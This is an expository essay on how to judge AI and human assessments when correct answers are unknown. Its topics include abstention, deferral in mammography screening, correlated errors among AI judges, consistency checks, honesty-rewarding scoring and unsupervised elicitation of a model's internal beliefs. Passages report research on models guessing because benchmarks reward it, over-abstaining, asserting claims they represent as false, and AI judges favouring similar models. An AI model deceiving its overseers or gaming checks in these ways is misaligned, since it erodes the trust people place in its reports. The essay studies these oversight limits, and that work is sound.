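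3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of misses.
4. For a new case, include every possible answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee is

Pr(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case and the n old ones were equally likely to have come in any order. Suppose n is 99 and α is 10 percent, so that the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. A poor system satisfies the guarantee too, but its sets are too large to be of much use.

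The system can abstain whenever its prediction set contains more than one answer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses conformal prediction to defer to one of several experts without training a new model.

The 90 percent guarantee applies to all sets together, so the system can be wrong more than 10 percent of the time when it gives a single answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 sets, 500 contain several answers and always include the right one. The other 500 contain a single answer, and 100 of those answers are wrong. The guarantee holds, since 900 sets contain the right answer, but the system is wrong on 20 percent of the cases where it gives a single answer. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If one patient in twenty is a child, the sets could contain the right answer for 92 percent of adults and only about 50 percent of children, and still reach 90 percent overall.

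Exchangeability fails if conditions have changed since the old cases were collected, or if an adversary can influence which cases arrive. Either could be true of the treaty crisis.

### Deferral in cancer screening

In medicine, deferral has been tested most thoroughly in breast cancer screening, where biopsies and later check-ups eventually show the correct diagnosis in most cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works with a diagnostic AI that the hospital cannot alter. It uses the AI's confidence score for an image to decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis or send the image to clinicians.

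To train CoDoC, the team needed the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test for each past case. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician is right more often. The British training data contained only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, so the team smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores to keep a few unusual cases from determining the rule.

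The test used stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate. When CoDoC deferred to this process, false positives fell by 25 percent and clinicians' workload by 66 percent, with no loss of cancers detected. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule could have significantly improved results with the other two, because their confidence scores did not separate the cases where clinicians were better from the rest. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical, since CoDoC made no decisions about actual patients.

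An American dataset in the same study shows how much the method depends on the definition of a cancer case. A woman counted as having cancer only if she had a positive biopsy within 120 days, and 13,780 of the 14,148 examinations led to no biopsy. By this measure, the radiologists caught 96.7 percent of cancers. The first British reader, whose patients had 39 months of follow-up, caught 62.7 percent. Some of the British cancers probably grew after the scan, but cancers that the American radiologists missed were also unlikely to be biopsied within 120 days, and without a biopsy they were not counted. A deferral rule trained on such records would overestimate the radiologists' accuracy and defer to them too often.

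Screening programmes have since tried related methods on current patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany. The AI tagged 56.7 percent of examinations as normal and alerted radiologists who were about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. About the same share of women in each group were recalled for further tests.

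The German radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal, but faster. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower. Radiologists had found cancer in only 45 of the 262,055 examinations with that tag. But this count leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

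A more direct test compared ordinary double reading with an AI-based strategy in the same 31,301 women. In the AI-based strategy, examinations that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that this strategy also detected over 15 percent more cancers and recalled around 14 percent more women. Because every woman had both readings, the team could see what radiologists found in the examinations that the AI would have cleared alone.

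An AI's confidence is separate from its risk score, since it can be sure that a scan shows cancer or unsure whether it is normal. Using 41,469 past Dutch examinations, Verboom and colleagues let an AI make recall decisions only when it was confident (AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists had to read 61.9 percent of the examinations, and that detection and recall were similar to those of double reading. Verboom thinks some women may eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their scans, but told the radiologists' society RSNA that the field has not reached that point yet.

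### Getting language models to admit ignorance

A screening AI gives a score for one disease, and its operator can make it abstain by setting a threshold on that score. A language model can answer almost any question in prose, so its developers and users have to get it to abstain in other ways. They can tell the model to say when it does not know, offer an "insufficient information" option, state the penalty for a wrong answer, or ask the question twice and withhold the answer if the replies conflict.

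Models from 2025 were poor at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24 percent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but often answer unsolvable problems anyway.

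Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits its ignorance. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose guessers. The remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if p − (1 − p)L is above zero, or

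p > L / (1 + L)

The model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure if the penalty L is 1, more than 75 percent sure if L is 3, and more than 90 percent sure if L is 9. This is Chow's rule in different units, with c equal to 1/(1 + L).

Besides scoring, their explanation covers the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that the model could learn. The team's later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves under simplified assumptions that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. Later training could teach the model to abstain on questions about such facts, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that these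 errors are inevitable.

The *Nature* article also reports an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this double check reduced wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions, but it also reduced right answers from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the double check improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

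Kalai and colleagues make a good case that the incentive exists, but the experiment does not measure how much of the guessing it causes. The reasoning-training result is at least consistent with their account, because such training usually rewards correct final answers.

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. It also measures a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In April 2026 the lowest rate of any model was 17 percent, according to Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) shows that by the start of November the lowest rate was 4 percent, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firm had removed the easiest questions in between, so the improvement is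 unlikely to come from an easier test.

The most accurate models are still not the best at abstaining. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which together imply about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Fable is better otherwise. Argon's hallucination rate of 4 percent also came with lower accuracy. Its net score was not in the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

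Models can also abstain too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked older open models about concepts that do not exist, and found that those that abstained most also tended to abstain more on real concepts. These models are partly just more reluctant to answer, and reluctance alone moves a model along its risk-coverage curve without improving the curve.

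### Setting a threshold without the answers

All of these methods rely on past cases with known answers, which developers use to draw a risk-coverage curve, train CoDoC and find a conformal cut-off. Abstention therefore works best where an overseer could have measured the system's accuracy anyway, and is weakest where the correct answers are unknown.

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. The rule can also fail when unfamiliar cases are mixed with familiar ones. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs such situations, including some in which the rule rejects every case that the best possible rule would accept,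 and others in which it accepts every case that the best rule would reject.

Suppose the treaty system answers only when it is more than 80 percent confident. Its developer chose that threshold because such answers were right 90 percent of the time on questions about trade and troop movements. On questions about a cabinet's intentions, equally confident answers might be right only 60 percent of the time. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should abstain on those questions, because the average penalty for answering is 0.4. It will answer them anyway, and the developer will have no outcomes to check the answers against and discover the mistake.

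Still, abstention can help without an exact threshold. If the system's least confident answers about cabinets are wrong more often than the others, withholding them will lower the error rate among the answers it gives, even if nobody knows how often either group is wrong. This condition is weaker than calibration. An official who is willing to accept fewer answers can also set an overcautious threshold.

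Evaluators who don't know the right answers can also test whether a system abstains by asking it questions they know are unanswerable. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and checked whether models chose "insufficient information". The best models, mostly older ones, did so 38 percent of the time. PhantomBench asked models about invented concepts. The models made up a meaning in 33 percent of cases, but when asked directly whether the concepts existed, they wrongly said yes in only 16 percent. The ministry could run a similar test before Friday by removing the most informative documents from the treaty file and asking again. If the system is just as confident about the cabinet's intentions without them, its confidence does not depend on the evidence as it should.

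Abstaining is the best reply to the problem of missing answers, but it only helps when evidence is missing. If the foreign government has planted a false document, the system has plenty of evidence and may be most confident where it is wrong. Withholding the answers it doubts would then remove some of its better ones.

### The analyst's duty to answer

American intelligence analysts work under nearly the opposite rule. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires them to present every judgment that would be useful to their readers, and not to avoid hard ones to reduce the risk of being wrong.

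Chow's rule can justify this duty to answer. If an analyst declines to judge whether a government will leave a treaty, the policymaker must still decide, perhaps from newspapers and a general impression of the country. If that impression is no better than a coin toss, the policymaker will be wrong half the time, so the expected loss from abstaining is at least 0.5 and the analyst should always answer. The duty is less convincing when a better-informed colleague could answer instead.

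The directive also counters a conflict of interest. An analyst may take the blame for a wrong warning but not for keeping quiet, and so may abstain more often than the policymaker would want. A company that sells forecasts has a similar motive to abstain. Developers who compete on accuracy benchmarks have a motive to answer, so their models may answer when they should abstain.

Abstaining can also hide information that would settle the decision. In the earlier example, preparing for a withdrawal was worthwhile once its probability passed 5 percent. Suppose the system estimates a 60 percent chance that the government will stay in the treaty. With an 80 percent threshold it will abstain, so the official won't learn that its estimate implies a 40 percent chance of withdrawal, eight times the level that justifies preparing.

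The official should give the 40 percent that much weight only if it rests on evidence, because a system that knows nothing about the cabinet can produce the same number. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that cannot answer explains where the user could find reliable information. ODNI also expects analysts to identify important gaps in what they know. The treaty system could give its 40 percent, add that it has seen no reports from inside the cabinet, and name the documents that would change its estimate. The official could then start preparing and spend the days before Friday looking for those documents.

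## Estimating reliability from agreement and consistency

The ministry has no answers it knows to be correct about what foreign cabinets intend, but before Friday it can easily get the treaty system's answers to related questions and other systems' answers to the original question. A *label-free estimate* of an assessor's accuracy uses only answers like these.

### Why no label-free method always works

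*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately any label-free method can estimate calibration error, the average gap between a system's stated probabilities and how often its claims are true. Suppose a system rates 1,000 claims at 90 percent. If 900 of them are true, the system is perfectly calibrated, but if only 500 are true, its calibration error is 40 points. Everything an overseer can observe without the answers is the same in both cases, so a label-free method must give the same estimate in both, and that estimate will be at least 20 points off in one of them.

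Wang compares two worlds that are as far apart as possible and finds a worst-case error of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a system that always reports 90 percent confidence, the figure is 0.45, because its calibration error can't exceed 0.9. Asking more questions would not reduce the worst-case error, and neither would having a second AI model grade the answers, because its grades could also be the same in both worlds.

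This result covers the worst case and doesn't show how likely the bad world is. Wang's conclusion that self-reported hallucination rates contain no information at all goes further than the theorem. In Wang's own tests on a large multiple-choice exam, models' confidence did predict which answers were right, but it mostly failed to predict how far off the confidence itself was. Wang also accepts that an overseer can do better by assuming that a system's errors follow a simple pattern with few unknowns. This assumption rules out some of the bad worlds, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the assumption holds.

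### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose judges A, B and C each label thousands of claims true or false. We don't know the right labels, but we can count how often two judges agree. A and B agree on 74 percent of the claims, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent.

If two judges have accuracies p and q and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

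agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a judge's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. Writing a, b and c for the three edges, the agreement figures give

ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32, bc = 0.24

Multiplying ab by ac and dividing by bc gives a² = 0.64, so a is 0.8. Then b is 0.6 and c is 0.4, and the judges are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time.

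The same figures also fit edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, which would mean that the judges are right only 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time. The calculation therefore needs the further assumption that the judges do better than chance. This is usually safe for arithmetic or spelling, but less safe when they are judging the intentions of a government that is trying to deceive them.

The method also needs many cases. With only 100 claims, B and C could easily agree on 57 by chance rather than the expected 62, and the formula would then give A an impossible accuracy of 102 percent.

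Shared errors do more damage because they can go undetected. Suppose B and C are both wrong on 14 percent of the claims, where independent judges with their accuracies would both be wrong on 6 percent. B and C then agree on 78 percent of the claims, and the same calculation gives accuracies of 76 percent for A, 96 percent for B and 81 percent for C. A is still the most accurate of the three, but the calculation ranks it last because B and C make many of the same mistakes. Nothing in the three agreement figures looks unusual, and collecting more claims would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

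### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The correlation between B's and C's errors in that example is about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that two judges go wrong on exactly the same cases. Real language models often come close to that figure or exceed it. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, statisticians say that they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

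independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

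Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings that the nine models have in common. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagreed about these sentences. This explanation is less plausible where people largely agree on the answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, found correlations of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families.

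| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Better models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choices, and the rate was higher for more accurate pairs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend after adjusting for the agreement expected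 from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. So an overseer who replaces weak judges with strong ones gets fewer errors, but agreement among the strong judges is less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

Mixing strong and weak judges helps make their judgments more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

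An overseer can partly predict which models will fail together without knowing the correct answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the replies of 38 models to open-ended prompts, two models at a time, because replies with more patterns in common compress better together. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs with the least in common shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most in common.

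A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Asking twice greatly reduced GPT-5's wrong answers in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues because repetition can expose guesses, but it can't expose an error that the model makes consistently.

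For the treaty report, the ministry could give the same file to three companies' models. If all three predict withdrawal, their agreement is perhaps equivalent to one and a half independent opinions, and less if the file contains a forged cable that would mislead any reader. One analyst with different documents might add more information than ten more models given the same file.

### Choosing among answers without labels

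In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to make the three-judge calculation work for judges that share errors. One AI model writes 50 or 100 answers to a question, and several other models, called verifiers, score each answer. The method has to pick a correct answer from the scores alone.

It builds on a 2015 technique that extends the calculation above. The technique uses the way verifiers' verdicts vary together to estimate how often each one accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. It assumes that most verifiers beat chance and that the errors of any three are independent. When used directly on language models, it did worse in seven of ten settings than averaging the scores.

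FUSE therefore checks for dependence first. With more than three judges, there are more agreement figures than unknown accuracies, so the figures usually conflict if the judges aren't independent. FUSE adjusts the score at which each judge counts as accepting an answer to minimize this conflict. It then estimates the judges' accuracies and uses them to combine the scores.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, a randomly chosen answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B was right 42.3 percent of the time. Picking the answer with the best average score raised this to 57.6 percent, and FUSE raised it to 64.4 percent. A rival method that was given the correct answers to 5 percent of the questions reached 64.1 percent. The gain was much smaller on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Random choice scored 52.1 percent, averaging scored 51.4 percent, and FUSE scored 54.3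 percent, which is about 14 more correct answers than random choice.

Lee and colleagues left out the questions on that exam for which no answer was correct, and only someone with an answer key can do that. The ministry may worry most that every available answer is wrong. The check that Lee and colleagues use for dependence can also miss a shared bias. If all the verifiers respond to how plausible an answer sounds, and are otherwise independent, their verdicts will pass the check. FUSE would then measure how well each verifier detects plausibility and report it as accuracy.

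### What inconsistency proves

An overseer can also compare a single system's answers with each other. Suppose the treaty system gives a 50 percent chance that the government withdraws by June and a 40 percent chance that it withdraws by December. A withdrawal by June is also a withdrawal by December, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one must be wrong by five points or more. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses the same pair of numbers to show that a contradiction can reveal an error that couldn't be seen in either forecast alone.

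In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models with ten rules of this kind. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must sum to one. They measured how badly a set of forecasts broke the rules by treating the probabilities as prices for bets and calculating how much someone could be certain of winning by betting at those prices.

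*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), named after the traditional term for such a set of bets, gives a real example from share-price forecasts. A model gave a 40 percent chance that a return would fall in one range, 38.33 percent that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 81.67 percent that it would fall in either. At those odds, a gambler pays 78.33 cents for a one-dollar bet on each narrow range and receives 81.67 cents for selling a one-dollar bet on the combined range. The payouts cancel, so the gambler keeps 3.34 cents whatever the market does.

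More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. But the training data of some models may have included the outcomes, and a model that has memorized the outcomes will be both accurate and consistent. Paleka and colleagues' earlier tests used events that happened after the models were trained, and there the strength of the correlation depended on the consistency rule. Consistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on one set of questions. For the sum-to-one rule, the correlation was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another.

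Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, because many different sets of forecasts are consistent and at most one matches the true probabilities. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent breaks no consistency rule, and neither does one who gives both an event and its opposite a 50 percent chance. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it used for the corrections, but not reliably more accurate. Training a system to pass consistency checks may likewise make the checks useless as evidence.

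Recent models have made the easy checks less informative. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models it tested already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder rule. Suppose the treaty system gives the prime minister a 60 percent chance of surviving a party vote, and puts the chance of withdrawal at 20 percent if he survives and 70 percent if he doesn't. The overall chance of withdrawal must then be

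0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40

If the system answers 65 percent when the official asks directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. Potash asked seven models questions with this structure, requesting each number in a separate conversation. Within every model, the direct answer tended to be less accurate when it was further from the calculated one. The gap did not show which answer to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers conflicted, the calculated answer was usually closer to the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error.

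The most consistent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, contradicted itself by only 1.5 percentage points on average. On the log-odds scale that Potash used, its average error was about four times its average inconsistency, so this check can't detect most of its error. The official should still run the check, since it takes minutes and a large contradiction would be a good reason to distrust the report. Consistent answers should reassure the official only a little.

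### Rewarding honest reports

When the assessors are people, or systems that a developer is still training, scoring can influence what they report. Ordinary scoring needs outcomes. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty without them. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

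log(share who gave the answer / share people predicted)

plus a reward for predicting the shares well. If 40 percent of analysts expect withdrawal when the typical prediction was 25 percent, those analysts score log 1.6, or 0.47. The 60 percent who expect the government to stay score log 0.8, or −0.22. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people expected, and a minority can earn more than the majority.

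Honest answers have the highest expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing it equally likely that 20 or 60 percent of analysts expect withdrawal. An analyst who expects it herself should raise her estimate of that share to 50 percent, and one who doesn't should lower his to about 33 percent. The first analyst therefore thinks that her colleagues, on average, underestimate how common her opinion is, so she expects to score best by stating it. Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, nobody gains by lying, provided there are many respondents and they share the same starting beliefs.

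But an honest answer can be wrong. If one forged document has convinced 40 percent of the analysts of something false, the Bayesian truth serum will still reward them for reporting that belief.

Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that will never resolve or will resolve too late. They ask one group of skilled forecasters to predict the median forecast of another such group, and pay them for accuracy. If each group expects the other to try hard to find the truth, the best way to predict the other's answer is to do the same. On questions that did resolve, forecasters under this scheme were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes. The researchers then used the method to estimate how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, where nobody can observe the results of policies that governments did not choose.

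Reciprocal scoring discourages people from using information that only they have. A forecaster who has just learned of the foreign minister's resignation may put the chance of withdrawal at 70 percent. If she thinks the other group hasn't heard and will say 40, she scores best by saying 40. The problem is worse for AI systems, because two copies of a model can predict each other's answers almost perfectly even if they know nothing about the subject. Training them on reciprocal scores could make them better at agreeing without making them more accurate.

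### Looking for truth inside the model

A model may represent a claim as false and still assert it, for instance because its training rewarded answers that people liked. *Unsupervised elicitation* aims to extract what a model already represents as true, without using any correct answers. One technique, contrast-consistent search, applies the sum-to-one rule to the model's internal activity. It presents each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looks for a pattern in the activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite values. Researchers hope that this pattern represents truth. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* instead trains the model on simple questions with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

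Both have done well on standard tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that those tests were too easy, and built new ones around three difficulties likely to arise in real use.

**Methods can pick up a feature more prominent than truth.** Many features besides truth split claims cleanly into two groups. When the team added a character who endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation reduced accuracy less. When the team asked about the factual correctness of politicians' statements, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

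**Imbalanced training examples.** Someone looking for rare sabotage will have mostly harmless cases to learn from. The team tested how well methods ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one. On maths problems, some methods worked surprisingly well even when every training example was wrong.

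The team mixed maths solutions with political value judgments that have no correct answer, such as what a government ought to do. A good method should be confident only about the maths. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all of them were about as confident about the value judgments as about the maths.

Canavan and colleagues tested two promising approaches. One combined many different patterns found without labels, in case one of them was truth, and the other combined unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training. Each helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. The experiments used models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first, and they did not cover every kind of method, so newer combinations may do better.

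Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct answers. They warn that when there are no known answers, as when trying to detect an AI system that breaks the law in ways people can't notice, a bad method may show no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically. In the treaty file, the most prominent pattern might be what the ministry's analysts believe. A method that picked up that pattern would give the official a confident answer that sounded right to the ministry's staff.

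## Judging an assessment by its sources and reasoning

Intelligence services have long had to use judgments they could not check against outcomes, because the outcomes become known late or never and the people who know the answer try to conceal it. The services therefore grade a judgment by who supplied the information, how that person could have known it, and how the analyst reasoned from it to the conclusion. The official can ask these questions about the treaty report before Friday without knowing what the foreign cabinet intends.

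A careful argument from good sources can still reach a false conclusion, and a guess can be right, so grading an assessment on its sources and reasoning helps only if well-founded assessments are true more often than poorly founded ones. That is plausible, but some popular ways of improving sources and reasoning have done badly when researchers tested them on problems with known answers.

### What American analysts have to show

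ICD 203 is the directive that tells American analysts not to avoid hard judgments. Besides its rules on expressing uncertainty, it has several requirements about the basis of a judgment.

ODNI expects analysts to describe how good their sources are. They should consider whether sources had access to what they describe, what motivates them, how old the information is, and whether an adversary may be trying to mislead. ODNI also encourages analysts to summarize which sources matter most to the main conclusions.

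Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. "The prime minister cancelled a meeting with the treaty's inspectors" is information. "He was not ill that day" is an assumption, and "the government intends to withdraw" is a judgment. If the argument would fail without an assumption, the analyst has to state that assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

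They must then assess plausible alternatives, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. The government might be threatening to withdraw only to win concessions. A bluffing government would also make hostile speeches, so the speeches are little help in deciding which explanation is right.

Finally, analysts should name indicators, meaning observations that would change the judgment. If the government means to leave, its lawyers should soon be drafting a formal notice. If it is bluffing, its diplomats will probably keep planning next year's inspections. An overseer can check some indicators long before the outcome is known. ODNI also wants analysts to say when a judgment differs from an earlier one. If the treaty system predicted last month that the government would stay, the official should find out whether new documents or a new version of the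 software produced the change.

### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report, that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making more. The claim about the facilities came mostly from the made-up account of an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on the programme as a chemical engineer. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, count his claims among the significant evidence that motivated the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

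American analysts could not question Curveball themselves, because German intelligence controlled access to him and passed on what he said. He wanted asylum, which gave him a reason to seem valuable. The Americans circulated almost 100 reports from him, which may have looked like more evidence than they were. If there was a 20 percent chance that he was inventing the whole story, the chance would still be about 20 percent after 100 reports that all agreed with each other, because a competent liar is consistent too.

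The Estimate also cited a second defector, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator five months earlier. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts began by assuming Iraq still had its old weapons programmes, and explained missing evidence as Iraqi concealment. With this reasoning, finding nothing could not count against the conclusion.

ODNI first issued ICD 203 in 2007, and its requirements closely match what went wrong. Policymakers would have learned from an honest source summary that the claim depended on one man whom no American analyst had interviewed, but they could not have learned from it that he was lying. A summary can also include doubts about a source only if they reach the person writing it, and the warning about the second defector did not. If an adversary has planted a forged cable in the treaty file, the system could describe its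 source accurately and still reach a false conclusion.

### Letters for sources, numbers for information

British naval intelligence developed a shorthand for grading raw reports during the Second World War. NATO still uses it under the name Admiralty Code. Each report gets a letter grade for its source and a number grade for its information.

| Letter | Is the source reliable? | Number | Is the information true? |
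|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Almost certainly |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably |
| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly |
| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | No | 5 | Unlikely |
| F | Nobody can tell | 6 | Nobody can tell |

The letter depends mainly on the source's track record, and the number depends mainly on how well the claim fits with what independent sources say. For example, a surprising claim from someone who has always been right is an A5, while a claim that others have confirmed is an E1 if it came from a habitual liar. Curveball arguably deserved an F, since American agencies had no earlier claims of his to check.

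Graders are supposed to assign the letter for the source and the number for the claim independently, but they mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Some matching is natural because reliable sources usually supply true information. But if a grader gives a claim a 2 only because its source is a B, the number adds no information, and a reader who takes it as separate confirmation will count the same opinion twice.

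Readers also have trouble with the codes. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains read reports with different codes and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They separately gave a probability for each code. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted their choices or did not distinguish the two camps.

Researchers ran a larger test in 2025 with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The participants saw only the codes, with no reports attached. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they rated the A5 information as more trustworthy. They therefore gave more weight to the content when judging accuracy and to the source when judging trustworthiness. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, so familiarity with the code seems to make little difference.

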